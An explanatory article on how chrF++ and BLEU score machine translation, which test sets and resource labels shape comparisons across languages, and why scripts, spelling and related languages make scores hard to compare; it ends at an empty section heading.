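# Translation quality gaps between languages: what chrF++ scores show and what they mean for fair multilingual AI

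## Low-resource languages, test sets and reference translations

Machine translation works far better for some languages than for others. Researchers often measure the difference with chrF++, which scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters and words it shares with a human translation of the same sentence. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues, 2024) reports chrF++ scores for translations from English into about 200 languages by NLLB, Meta's open translation model. French scored 67.2, while Fon, a language spoken mainly in Benin, scored 20.6.

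chrF++ measures how closely a translation matches a human one, so a good translation can score well below 100 because the human translator chose other words. The scores therefore don't mean that two-thirds of the French and one-fifth of the Fon are right. The scale also varies by language. Simplified Chinese scores 17.0, below Fon, and Japanese scores 24.8, although both languages have enormous amounts of training text. Much of that shortfall comes from the writing systems, since a Chinese word is often only one or two characters long and leaves few characters to match. French and Fon both use the Latin alphabet, so the script can't explain most of the 47 points between them. Bad translation probably explains a lot of the gap, but grammar, spelling and the human translation used for comparison also contribute. Choenni and colleagues scored only 100 sentences per language, which is enough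 to establish a 47-point gap but far too few to interpret a gap of one or two points.

The model is Meta's NLLB-200, which Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues introduced in *No Language Left Behind* (2022). It is a single system that translates between any two of 202 languages. The largest version has 54.5 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts in training) and activates only part of its network for any given piece of text. Meta also released ordinary versions with 3.3 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, and two more, with 1.3 billion and 600 million, that it trained to imitate the largest. Choenni and colleagues tried the 600-million and 3.3-billion versions, found the bigger one substantially better for languages with little data, and used it from then on.

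Meta's newer model family, Omnilingual Machine Translation (OMT), supports more than 1,600 languages, according to *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026). This is a generous definition of support, as it counts languages in which translation is better than trivial. OMT-LLaMA extends Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 language models and comes in sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. OMT-NLLB keeps the older design, with one component that processes the source text and another that generates the translation, and it can translate into only about 250 languages.

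### How a translation test works

People translate a fixed set of source sentences into the target language to create the reference. The system translates the same sentences without seeing the reference, and a program scores how much the two texts overlap. If the reference reads "The boat left at dawn" and the system writes "The ship departed at daybreak", the overlap is small even though the meaning is the same. Such differences in wording partly even out over a thousand sentences, so researchers report scores for whole test sets and rarely for single sentences.

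Every test also has a direction. "Into English" means English is the target language, and "out of English" means it is the source. The French and Fon scores are for translation out of English. Alastruey and colleagues tested the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 in both directions between English and five African languages (Bambara, Ganda, Mossi, Wolof and Yoruba). The average chrF++ was 39.8 into English and 29.0 out of it.

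Some of that difference reflects real ability. Models can often interpret a sentence in a language they cannot write reliably, which Alastruey and colleagues call the generation bottleneck. The rest comes partly from how translations are scored. The scoring program compares every translation into English with the same English text, whatever the source language. It compares translations out of English with texts in each target language, such as Wolof or Yoruba, which differ in word length and spelling conventions. Into-English scores are therefore easier to compare between languages, but they don't measure the quality of the text a Wolof reader would receive, which is the text that matters to many speakers.

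A translation test doesn't need English as the source or target language. Costa-jussà and colleagues evaluated all 40,602 possible directions among 202 languages, but most published comparisons still include English.

### FLORES-200 and FLORES+

The 100 sentences per language came from FLORES-200, the test set that Costa-jussà and colleagues built alongside the model. It consists of 3,001 English sentences, averaging 21 words, from 842 web articles, about a third each from Wikinews, Wikijunior (children's non-fiction) and Wikivoyage (travel guides). Professional translators put the same sentences into more than 200 languages, so the set can test translation between any two of them. Meta published 997 sentences for development and 1,012 for testing, and kept the other 992 hidden behind an evaluation server.

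Scores depend on the reference translations, so how Meta obtained them matters. Translators had to be native speakers with a high level of English and at least two or three years of professional experience. They translated 200 sentences first and continued after a separate team of reviewers had commented on them. The reviewers then checked a 20% sample of the finished translation, and a language entered the set once its quality score reached 90%. For the 73 languages that went through this full procedure, the work took 119 days on average and 287 in the slowest case, and ten languages needed retranslation. Qualified reviewers were so scarce for some languages that Meta relaxed the requirements. References that meet the 90% threshold can still contain errors, which can lower the score of a correct translation.

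Some entries in FLORES-200 were not translated directly from English. Translators adapted the Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni, Tunisian and Najdi Arabic texts from the Modern Standard Arabic version, and the Arabic-script texts in Acehnese, Banjar and Minangkabau are transliterated from the Latin-script texts. Counts of "languages" in this field usually list such varieties and scripts separately. For example, Kashmiri in Arabic script and Kashmiri in Devanagari are two of the 204 entries.

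FLORES+ is the maintained successor, and language communities have added more languages to it. The early 2025 edition that Alastruey and colleagues use has 213 varieties in its main test portion. It keeps the same English sentences and has the same weaknesses. The text is edited, informative prose, with no chat or fiction. Translators had little context, for instance about the gender of a person whom the English identifies only by name or job title. The text also came from the public web, so it may be in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

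### BOUQuET

Meta responded to these weaknesses by writing a test set from scratch. *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) describes how linguists wrote 250 sentences in each of seven languages (French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Russian and Spanish), 1,750 in total, and then translated their own sentences into English. Egyptian Arabic was later added as an eighth language. The sentences form paragraphs, and each one has notes on who is speaking to whom and how formally. They cover eight domains: fiction, dialogue, social media posts, social media comments, how-to instructions, other web pages, opinion pieces, and a remainder that includes speeches and signs.

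The choice of languages lets translators work from whichever larger language they know best, since it is much easier to find someone who speaks both Guarani and Spanish than someone who speaks both Guarani and English. By 2026 the set had grown to 275 varieties from 56 language families. Alastruey and colleagues found that including French, Indonesian, Swahili and Spanish as source languages made translators easier to find, and that agencies which worked only from English delivered worse translations at higher cost. This calls for some caution about FLORES-200, whose references in small languages mostly depend on people who read English well.

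BOUQuET may also be easier. Andrews and colleagues ran three systems on it and on an earlier Meta set of chat, news and health texts, and all three did better on BOUQuET. For the five African languages, the average scores on BOUQuET are close to those on FLORES+, at 31.8 and 29.0 respectively out of English, and 39.4 and 39.8 into English. Five languages are too few to show that the two sets are interchangeable, and their scores should not be compared as if they measured the same thing.

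### What "low-resource" counts

French is a high-resource language and Fon is a low-resource one by any definition in use, but for languages between those extremes, the label depends on who applies it.

Costa-jussà and colleagues classify languages by the amount of parallel text they have, meaning sentences paired with their translations. They call a language low-resource if it has fewer than one million distinct, publicly available sentence pairs with the other languages in their set. They count pairs with any of these languages, not only English, because much of the translated text in French-speaking Africa, for example, is likely to be paired with French. By this rule, 150 of their roughly 200 languages are low-resource.

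Alastruey and colleagues keep the one-million line and add three more. They count parallel "documents", most of which are single sentences:

- high: more than 50 million
- mid: 1 million to 50 million
- low: 40,000 to 1 million
- very low: 1,000 to 40,000
- zero: fewer than 1,000

The team chose the thresholds between levels partly by looking at results. When they plotted the quality of OMT's Bible translations against the amount of parallel text, quality rose clearly beyond one million pairs and changed again near 40,000, which is about what a language has with a Bible translation and one other source. Since the team wanted levels that track translation quality, it is not surprising that average scores fall from level to level. The exceptions are more informative. Some languages with almost no parallel text translate well, apparently because they closely resemble a language with a lot of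 it. A few with over a million pairs translate badly, and the team suspects poor or very narrow data, or a rare script.

The Bible row in the table is the Gospel of John, which the OMT team kept out of its own training data. It covers far more languages than any other test set, but it is all in one old-fashioned style, and other models have very likely been trained on it.

| Test set (language varieties) | High | Mid | Low | Very low | Zero | Total | Domains |
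|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 25 | 71 | 172 | 1,289 | 4 | 1,561 | 1 |
| BOUQuET | 23 | 72 | 79 | 48 | 53 | 275 | 8 |
| FLORES+ | 24 | 82 | 73 | 31 | 3 | 213 | 3 |

An average score over FLORES+ mostly reflects languages with at least 40,000 sentence pairs and includes almost none of the languages with the fewest.

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted about 2,500 languages into classes from 0 to 5 by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which stand in for unlabelled text. They ignored the size of the datasets because tasks differ too much in how much data they need. A translation system needs millions of examples, while a question-answering system can manage with about 100,000. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese, while Class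 0 has 2,191, or 88% of the total, with practically no labelled or unlabelled data.

Later work has not changed the top of this ranking. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) sorted the languages again into the same classes and found that resources are still concentrated in languages with official status and many speakers. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) uses the updated classes and still has only seven languages in class 5. At least three-quarters of the class 0 languages had nothing on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets and models.

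The sentence-pair count and the Joshi classes can rank two languages in opposite order. Costa-jussà and colleagues label Zulu high-resource, but Joshi and colleagues put it only in class 2. Cebuano, from the Philippines, is low-resource in the first system and class 3 in the second. Swahili and Amharic are both in class 2, yet only Swahili passes the threshold of one million sentence pairs. These differences aren't errors, because a language can have an active Wikipedia but few translated sentences, or the reverse. The labels don't determine the scores either. Choenni and colleagues measured 57.9 for translation into "low-resource" Cebuano and 51.7 into "high-resource" Zulu.

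A language's resource label can also change for other reasons. New data can move a language across a threshold, and a team with private data gets a different total from a team that counts only public data. Text in an Arabic dialect may be labelled simply "Arabic", which makes the dialect look poorer in data than it is. For a language model, the relevant measure is how much text in the language its training data contains, and this varies between models. Choenni and colleagues give the example of Indonesian, which is among the top three languages by amount of training text in one well-known multilingual model, 13th in another and 22nd in a third. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues that the term "low-resource" has little scientific use without a defined scale, and proposes eleven dimensions for one. For translation scores, the number of sentence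 pairs is the most relevant measure, because translation systems learn mainly from parallel text.

None of the three definitions is based on the number of speakers. Joshi and colleagues open with two unnamed national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. According to estimates that Alastruey and colleagues cite, slightly under half of humanity has one of the 20 largest languages as a first language, and the rest are spread over more than 7,000 others. About 88% of people use one of the 200 largest as a first or second language, leaving roughly a billion who use none of them. An unweighted average of chrF++ over 200 languages gives Fon the same weight as Mandarin. If the average were weighted by native speakers, the 20 largest languages would account for almost half of the result.

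## How chrF++ is computed

chrF++ compares n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent characters or words. The word "cat" contains the character 2-grams "ca" and "at", and the phrase "the cat sat" contains the word 2-grams "the cat" and "cat sat". Maja Popović of Humboldt University of Berlin introduced chrF, which uses only characters, in 2015. Two years later, Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, added single words and word pairs.

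A program calculates the score in six steps:

1. It removes the spaces from the machine's output and from the reference, and lists every character n-gram of length 1 to 6 in each.
2. It goes back to the original texts, splits punctuation from the words, and lists the single words and the pairs of adjacent words. Each text now has eight lists.
3. For each of the eight lengths, it counts the n-grams that the two texts share. If an n-gram occurs twice in the output and once in the reference, that counts as one match.
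4. It divides the matches by the number of n-grams in the output, which gives the precision, and by the number in the reference, which gives the recall.
5. It averages the eight precisions into P and the eight recalls into R.
6. It combines P and R into one number, usually multiplied by 100:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Precision falls when the output contains text that the reference lacks, and recall falls when the output leaves out text that the reference contains. β sets the balance between them, and at the usual value of 2 the formula becomes 5PR / (4P + R). chrF is the same calculation without the word lists, so it averages over six lengths instead of eight.

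### A worked example

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat" and the system writes "the cat sits". Without spaces, the reference has 9 characters ("thecatsat") and the system's output has 10 ("thecatsits").

| n-gram | Matches | In output | In reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 8 | 10 | 9 | 0.800 | 0.889 |
| 2 characters | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 3 characters | 5 | 8 | 7 | 0.625 | 0.714 |
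| 4 characters | 4 | 7 | 6 | 0.571 | 0.667 |
| 5 characters | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 6 characters | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 1 word | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 words | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Average | | | | 0.591 | 0.661 |

The 2-gram "ts" occurs twice in the output, once across the gap in "cat sits" and once at the end of "sits", but only once in the reference, so it adds one match. With P = 0.591 and R = 0.661, the formula gives 0.646, or a chrF++ of 64.6. Averaging only the six character rows gives P = 0.594 and R = 0.687, for a chrF of 66.6.

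chrF++ gives all eight lengths equal weight, although they are not equally informative. In *CHRF deconstructed*, Popović (2016) measured how well each character length on its own agreed with human rankings of translations. Single characters did worst, probably because unrelated sentences in the same language share most of their letters, and 3-grams did best. Popović then tried three weightings that gave single characters less weight, but none clearly beat equal weights.

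### Why recall weighs more

A system can get high precision by writing very little. If it stops after "the cat", every n-gram it wrote is in the reference, so precision is 1.0, but recall is 0.52. With β = 1, which weights precision and recall equally, the truncated output would score 68.6 and "the cat sits" would score 62.4. With β = 2, the truncated output scores 57.8 and "the cat sits" scores 64.6. Most readers would probably also prefer the sentence with the wrong tense to the one with no verb.

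In the 2016 paper, Popović chose β = 2 after trying eleven values from 1/6 to 6 on 20 collections of translations from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs competitions and has people judge the entries. Kendall's τ measured how well the scores agreed with human rankings, with 1 meaning identical rankings and 0 meaning unrelated ones. On average τ was 0.330 at β = 1/6, 0.365 at β = 1, 0.370 at β = 2 and 0.367 at β = 6. Favouring precision clearly lowers agreement, but the exact value of β hardly matters above 1. Most of the small gain from β = 1 to β = 2 came from translation out of English, where τ rose from 0.342 to 0.353.

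A β of 3 also did about as well as 2 in the 2017 tests. Popović chose 2 because developers sometimes tune a system to maximize the score, and one team had found that tuning with β = 3 led to overly long sentences. Popović describes β as the number of times recall outweighs precision, but the formula squares β, so with β = 2 recall has four-fifths of the weight in the harmonic mean and precision has one-fifth.

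### How BLEU treats the same near miss

BLEU, which IBM researchers developed in the early 2000s, is older and better known than chrF++. It counts runs of one to four whole words and measures only their precision (SacreBLEU, *bleu.py*). Instead of measuring recall, it applies a "brevity penalty", which lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference. It combines the four precisions using a geometric mean (the fourth root of their product), so one precision of zero makes the score zero.

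With default settings, "the cat sits" gets a BLEU score of 0 against the reference "the cat sat". Two of its three words and one of its two word pairs match, but its only three-word run does not, and the sentence is too short to have a four-word run. An optional setting for single sentences leaves out four-word runs, and a smoothing rule counts the failed three-word run as half a match, which raises BLEU to 55.0. This setting lets us compare BLEU and chrF++ on other wrong outputs for "the cat sat".

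| Output | chrF++ | BLEU (single-sentence setting) |
|---|---|---|
| the cat spat | 67.4 | 55.0 |
| the cat sits | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| the cat | 57.8 | 60.7 |
| the cat ran | 53.6 | 55.0 |
| the rat sat | 42.6 | 34.7 |

BLEU treats "sits", "spat" and "ran" as equally wrong when the reference word is "sat". chrF++ gives partial credit for shared letters, which helps in languages where one word takes many forms and a translator can pick a slightly different ending without changing the meaning much. Because this credit depends on spelling, "the cat spat" scores higher than "the cat sits" against the reference "the cat sat", even though it means something else entirely. An error in the middle of a sentence also lowers the score more than the same error at the end, because more runs of letters include it, which is why "the rat sat" scores so badly with a single wrong letter.

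The zero is partly because the sentence is so short, but the difference between the scores persists in longer ones. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output has "sits" for "sat", every run of four words in the output includes the wrong verb, so none matches. BLEU, with its default smoothing, is 38.0 and chrF++ is 68.3. Over a whole test set, some four-word runs nearly always match, so zeros are rare. They are common enough for single sentences that researchers have proposed many fixes. Chen and Cherry compared seven of them in 2014.

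To see whether partial credit matters to human judges, Popović compared character and word scores with people's ratings of individual translations in three small collections. Both scores were low and about equally spread out for badly rated sentences, but word scores varied far more than character scores for the best-rated ones. Among English-to-Serbian translations with the top rating, the standard deviation was 25.0 points for the word score and 7.7 for chrF, which means that many good translations received low word scores. The Serbian and Irish collections had only about 200 sentences each, so the numbers are rough. The pattern still matters for low-resource languages because chrF's advantage over word matching appeared mainly where translation was already good.

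BLEU scores also depend on how text is split into words, which is a problem for languages like Japanese that don't put spaces between them. In an example from the documentation of SacreBLEU, the standard program for computing these scores, the same Japanese output gets 2.1 with the default word splitter and 14.5 with a Japanese one. A variant called spBLEU gets around this by splitting every language with SentencePiece, a program that learns common character sequences from a collection of text. SacreBLEU offers two such splitters, learned from FLORES-101 and FLORES-200. They split text differently, so researchers who report spBLEU have to specify which one they used.

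### The 2017 test against human ratings

Popović added words to chrF because word scores seemed too low for good translations, and chrF scores seemed slightly too high for some bad ones. Popović tested the combination on sentences from WMT-15 and WMT-16 that people had rated individually for quality, computing Pearson's correlation between the ratings and the scores (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 is none). Ten of the twelve collections of sentences were translated into English from Czech, German, Finnish, Romanian, Russian or Turkish, and the other two from English into Russian.

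Mean correlations were as follows:

- word n-grams of length 1 to 4: 0.526
- word n-grams of length 1 to 2: 0.552
- chrF: 0.574
- chrF+, which adds single words to chrF: 0.583
- chrF++, which adds single words and word pairs: 0.585

chrF++ beat chrF in eleven of the twelve collections, so the improvement looks real, but it is only 0.011. It is also smaller than the gain from moving from words to characters in the first place. A correlation of 0.585 means that the score accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings between sentences, which leaves a lot of room for a good sentence to score badly.

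The bigger limitation is that English and Russian were the only target languages. For Russian, which has many word endings, chrF+ did better than chrF++ in both collections. Popović concluded that there wasn't enough data to tell which version was better and asked for tests on more languages. None of the ratings came from translation into a low-resource language, so the experiment can't show that chrF++ works for Fon or Wolof, where researchers have since used it heavily.

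Popović submitted chrF but not chrF++ for Chinese to the WMT-17 metrics competition, because he considered the notion of "Chinese words" generally unclear. Many later evaluations still compute chrF++ for Chinese, including one by Choenni and colleagues in which Simplified Chinese scored 17.0. The program splits text into words at spaces, so it usually treats a whole Chinese sentence as one word. The two word lists then match almost nothing, which can lower the score by up to a quarter.

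### Sentence scores and corpus scores

The example above scored one sentence. There are two ways to get a single score for a test set of a thousand sentences. A corpus-level score adds up the matches and totals from all the sentences for each of the eight lengths, then computes P, R and F once. A sentence-level average computes F for every sentence and averages the results.

Suppose a test set has two sentences. The first is translated as "the cat sits" when the reference is "the cat sat", which scores 64.6. The second, "the cat sat on the mat", matches its reference exactly and scores 100. The average of the sentence scores is 82.3, but the corpus-level score is 89.3 because the second sentence is nearly twice as long and contributes more n-grams. The example exaggerates the difference, but in any test set long sentences have more influence on the corpus-level score than on the average,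 which weights all sentences equally.

SacreBLEU reports the corpus-level score for a test set by default, but averaging sentence scores may be a better choice. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) compared three versions of chrF: the corpus-level score, the average of sentence scores, and the average of corpus-level scores on 1,000 random resamples of the test set. The average of sentence scores agreed better with human judgements than the corpus-level score did.

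Resampling also shows how much of a difference between systems could be due to chance. SacreBLEU draws 1,000 random versions of the test set, scores each one and reports the spread. In its example, an English-to-German system has a chrF of 52.0, plus or minus 0.4. The program can also compare two systems on the same resampled sentences, which is a more sensitive test than checking whether their ranges overlap.

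### SacreBLEU settings and what the labels mean

SacreBLEU exists because published BLEU scores were not comparable. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found differences of up to 1.8 points between common ways of computing BLEU, mostly because researchers split and cleaned the reference text differently. Post's solution was a program that takes plain text, does the splitting itself and prints a "signature" listing its settings. For chrF++ the signature records:

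- the number of references, usually one
- whether capital letters count as different from small ones (they do, by default)
- the longest character n-gram, 6
- the longest word n-gram, which is 0 by default and has to be set to 2 for chrF++
- whether character n-grams include spaces (they don't, by default)
- how the program handles sentences too short to have n-grams of every length
- the version of the program

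The word setting causes the most confusion. When asked for chrF, SacreBLEU uses characters only. The same English-to-German output scores 52.0 on chrF and 49.0 on chrF++. That 3-point difference is larger than the chrF gap between that system and the weakest of the four in the same example, which scores 49.3. Comparing one paper's chrF with another's chrF++ could easily give the wrong ranking of two systems.

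The labels can be confusing. The 2 in "chrF2" is the value of β, not a reference to word pairs, as the translation software vendor Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* page explains. SacreBLEU calls its version of chrF++ "chrF2++". Hugging Face's SacreBLEU wrapper also leaves words out by default. According to Lightning AI's *ChrF Score* page, the chrF function in the TorchMetrics library includes words and word pairs by default, so its default score is really chrF++.

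NLTK, another popular library, computes the score differently. The *Source code for nltk.translate.chrf_score* lists Popović as its author, but it uses β = 3, leaves out word n-grams and averages sentence scores. It also computes a separate F for each n-gram length and then averages those, instead of averaging precision and recall first. For "the cat sits" it returns 0.676 (67.6 on SacreBLEU's scale), while SacreBLEU's chrF is 66.6. Nearly all of that one-point difference comes from β, because the order of averaging has almost no effect here (applied to chrF++, NLTK's order would change 64.6 to 64.5).

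Very short sentences are an exception because they lack some of the sequences chrF++ compares. If the reference and the output are both "Stop", there are no character 5-grams, character 6-grams or word pairs. By default, SacreBLEU skips the missing lengths and gives a score of 100. An optional setting counts them as practically zero, which lowers the score to 62.5 and reproduces the results of Popović's original program, NLTK and the older translation toolkit Moses. According to the changelog reproduced on Safety's *Sacrebleu* page, the choice affects only sentence-level scores for very short sentences. It could still matter for a test set full of chat messages or signs.

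Differences in scale are easier to spot. Version 2.0.0 of SacreBLEU put all its scores on a scale from 0 to 100, but some papers still use 0 to 1, including *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026). That paper also calls the precision and recall in chrF++ "word-level", although six of the eight n-gram lengths are for characters. A paper's description may therefore not be enough to tell which score it computed.

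The signature would answer nearly all of these questions, but researchers often leave it out. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that many researchers compared their scores with ones copied from earlier work without knowing how the earlier authors had processed the text. In the review's own test, normalizing punctuation and splitting words aggressively raised the BLEU scores of the same translations by several points. Character n-grams avoid most of the word-splitting problem, but chrF++ scores from two papers are safe to compare only if the settings, test set and references are the same.

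## Why chrF++ differs between languages and scripts at equal quality

Two equally good translations into different languages can get very different chrF++ scores. Suppose the reference is "he is very happy" and the system writes "he is very glad". In Chinese, the same change turns the reference 他很高兴 into 他很快乐. Few readers would object to either translation, but the English one scores 57.7 and the Chinese one 16.7.

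| n-gram | English: matches (output, reference) | Chinese: matches (output, reference) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 9 (12, 13) | 2 (4, 4) |
| 2 characters | 7 (11, 12) | 1 (3, 3) |
| 3 characters | 6 (10, 11) | 0 (2, 2) |
| 4 characters | 5 (9, 10) | 0 (1, 1) |
| 5 characters | 4 (8, 9) | none exist |
| 6 characters | 3 (7, 8) | none exist |
| 1 word | 3 (4, 4) | 0 (1, 1) |
| 2 words | 2 (3, 3) | none exist |

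In English, precision averages 0.611 and recall 0.570, for a chrF++ score of 57.7. The Chinese sentences are too short to contain runs of five or six characters, so the program averages over only the five lengths that exist: (0.5 + 0.333 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.167.

Most of the difference comes from how much meaning each character carries. The changed word takes up half of the Chinese sentence, and every run of three characters includes part of it. The missing spaces lower the Chinese score by a few more points because the whole sentence counts as one word. Without the word rows, English scores 53.4 and Chinese 20.8.

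Chinese can also be written in pinyin, which uses Latin letters and puts spaces between words. In pinyin without tone marks, the output is "ta hen kuaile" and the reference is "ta hen gaoxing", and the score for the same translation rises from 16.7 to 34.9.

### Chinese, Japanese and Korean scores

The effect is just as visible in real systems. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) evaluates three families of open language models on translating FLORES-200 sentences between 44 languages. The paper calls its metric chrF but uses the settings of chrF++. The table gives average scores over all source languages for Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (14 billion).

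| Target language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62.4 | 59.4 |
| French | 55.7 | 52.2 |
| Italian | 49.7 | 46.0 |
| Swahili | 49.0 | 28.9 |
| Thai | 39.7 | 35.4 |
| Korean | 29.0 | 25.4 |
| Japanese | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| Amharic | 24.5 | 7.9 |
| Chinese | 21.5 | 19.5 |

Gemma 3's chrF++ score for Swahili is more than twice its score for Chinese. Qwen3, which a Chinese company built, scores lower in Chinese than in any of the other 43 languages except Amharic. Differences in translation quality alone cannot plausibly explain these scores. Al Ali and colleagues attribute the low Chinese scores to the amount of information in each character and decline to compare scores across target languages.

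Japanese mixes Chinese characters with two sets of syllable signs. Korean has an alphabet but groups its letters into syllable blocks, and chrF++ counts each block as one character. NLLB-200 scored 21.5 when translating into Japanese and 27.9 into Korean, compared with 46.1 from Japanese and 48.0 from Korean. The model could still be translating badly into both languages, but that is unlikely when they have so much training text.

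Al Ali and colleagues built an alternative to chrF, which they call PMI (pointwise mutual information). It is the logarithm of the factor by which the source sentence raises the probability that the model assigns to its own translation. If a language is hard to predict in general, the probabilities with and without the source are both low, and much of the language's own effect cancels out. They then compared each measure with a prediction based on the model's internal representations of the languages. Chinese scored far below the prediction on chrF, while the outliers on PMI were smaller and differed from model to model. This suggests that chrF itself caused the Chinese shortfall. The evidence is indirect, since PMI relies on the model's own probabilities, and the team says it cannot establish that PMI is fully independent of the language.

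### Syllables and missing vowels

*ParsTranslit* (2025), a paper on converting Tajik text into Persian script, calls chrF "language-independent" because it works on characters. This is true in that the same program runs on any language without a tool for splitting words, but the scores still depend on what counts as a character in each script.

Amharic and Tigrinya use the Ethiopic script, in which one character stands for a consonant and its vowel. In Amharic, "he broke" is ሰበረ and "they broke" is ሰበሩ. Only the last vowel differs, but this changes the whole last character. If a system writes one word for the other, chrF++ is 29.2. In Latin letters ("sebere" and "seberu"), the same mistake scores 50.7 because the r still matches.

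Abugidas are scripts that write a consonant and its vowel as a unit. Some store each unit as a single character, which shortens words. Many others, such as the Devanagari script of Hindi, store most vowel signs as separate characters, so the effect should be weaker. Abjads, such as the Arabic and Hebrew scripts, leave out most short vowels, which also shortens words. Bapna, Caswell and colleagues (2022) warn in *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* that chrF behaves differently for abugidas and abjads because there are fewer characters to match. They add that for Chinese and Japanese, chrF works much like BLEU.

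For abjads the penalty looks small. Gemma 3 scores 44.2 into Arabic, 45.7 into Hebrew and 44.5 into Hindi, about the same as into Greek (44.0), which writes all its vowels. The Ethiopic script is more worrying. Bapna and colleagues at Google had people rate translations from English into 28 languages on a scale from 0 (nonsense or wrong language) to 6 (perfect). Tigrinya got the highest average rating, 5.4, and the lowest chrF, 22.0. Native speakers confirmed that the Tigrinya references were good too, and the team called the low scores something of a mystery. The script probably explains part of the low chrF but can't explain all of it, because BLEU, which compares whole words, was also very low, at 3.7.

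### Missing spaces and long words

Lao, Thai and Khmer also have no spaces between words. For *LaoBench*, a set of Lao tests for language models, Gao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ran a Lao word splitter before computing BLEU, which has the same problem here as in Japanese. They also reported chrF++, which depends less on splitting, although two of its eight lists are lists of words. If the six character lists averaged 60 and the two word lists averaged 40 after proper splitting, the score would be 55 with a splitter and about 45 without one. In the table above, Thai scores 39.7 and Korean 29.0, although Korean has spaces and Thai doesn't, so density of characters seems to matter more than spacing.

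The opposite problem arises in languages that pack a whole phrase into one word. In Kalaallisut, the main language of Greenland, "Without my car, I wouldn't be able to get to work" is two words: "Biileqanngikkuma suliartorsinnaanavianngilanga". Turkish offers a smaller example. "They are coming from your house" is "evinizden geliyorlar", and "from our house" is "evimizden". If a system writes "our" for "your", the scores are:

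| | chrF (characters only) | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| English | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| Turkish | 81.0 | 67.0 |

The Turkish and English character scores are close, but including word matches lowers the Turkish score by 14 points and the English score by only about 3. The Turkish sentence has just two words, so one wrong word removes half of its word matches and its only word-pair match. The gap would shrink in longer sentences. Still, although including words brought chrF++ slightly closer to human ratings for English and Russian, it also brought back some of the bias that character matching was meant to remove.

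Bapna and colleagues used plain chrF for this reason, and they tried to show where it disagrees with BLEU. They derived a rough conversion from the low-resource languages with simpler word forms: expected BLEU = 0.75 × chrF − 15, with both on a scale from 0 to 100. They intended it only for flagging odd cases.

| Target language | chrF | Expected BLEU | Actual BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sotho | 47.6 | 20.7 | 20.3 |
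| Bhojpuri | 42.7 | 17.0 | 16.7 |
| Kalaallisut | 40.6 | 15.5 | 5.3 |
| Oromo | 40.1 | 15.1 | 3.8 |
| Luganda | 39.8 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Tigrinya | 22.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

The team thinks BLEU underrates languages like Kalaallisut and Luganda, where a slightly wrong ending makes a whole long word count as wrong. This is probably right, but chrF may overrate Oromo, because Oromo spelling doubles many letters and each correct piece of a word therefore yields more matching characters. Neither metric gives a reliable ranking of the five languages with a chrF of about 40 or more.

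### Unsettled spelling

A good translation loses points if its spelling differs from the reference's. "The color of the harbor" scores 64.2 against "the colour of the harbour", slightly less than "the cat sits" scores against "the cat sat". English has two well-known standards, and a test set can use one. Many smaller languages have no agreed standard for spelling or dialect. Bapna and colleagues note that in some of them, even the computer codes for the letters vary.

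The most extreme case is a language written in two scripts. *A Large-Scale Study of Machine Translation in the Turkic Languages* (Mirzakhalov, Babu and colleagues, 2021) reports that speakers of several Turkic languages have switched between Arabic, Latin and Cyrillic letters over the past century, and that some still use different scripts in different countries. A perfect Uzbek translation in Cyrillic shares almost nothing with a Latin reference except digits and punctuation, so its score would be close to zero. To avoid this, the team converted all its Uzbek text to Latin and all its Karakalpak text to Cyrillic. Such conversion is never fully reliable, partly because of the many loanwords.

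### Credit for the wrong language

Besides lowering the scores of good translations because of spelling differences, chrF++ can raise the scores of bad translations when they are in a language similar to the target. Suppose a user asks for Portuguese, the reference is "o governo anunciou novas medidas" ("the government announced new measures"), and the system answers in Spanish with "el gobierno anunció nuevas medidas". Only "medidas" is a Portuguese word, but the chrF++ score is 47.7, almost three times that of the good Chinese sentence. Without word matches, the score would be 60.2.

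In the Google ratings, translations into Nigerian Pidgin, which is close to English, had a chrF of 57.5, the highest of the 28 languages. But the human raters gave them 2.7 out of 6 and called a fifth of them nonsense or the wrong language, and native speakers the team trusted said they were unusable. Output meant to be Dogri, a language of northern India, was often misspelled Hindi. The likely cause is that web text collected for a small language often includes text in a larger related language, so the model learns a mixture.

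Alastruey and colleagues found that all the models they tested tended to produce the wrong language when the target language was rare. They used a language-identification program to correct their other metrics for this, but left chrF++ uncorrected. Languages with a widely used relative, such as Pidgin, are therefore more likely to get inflated chrF++ scores than isolated ones.

### What useless output scores

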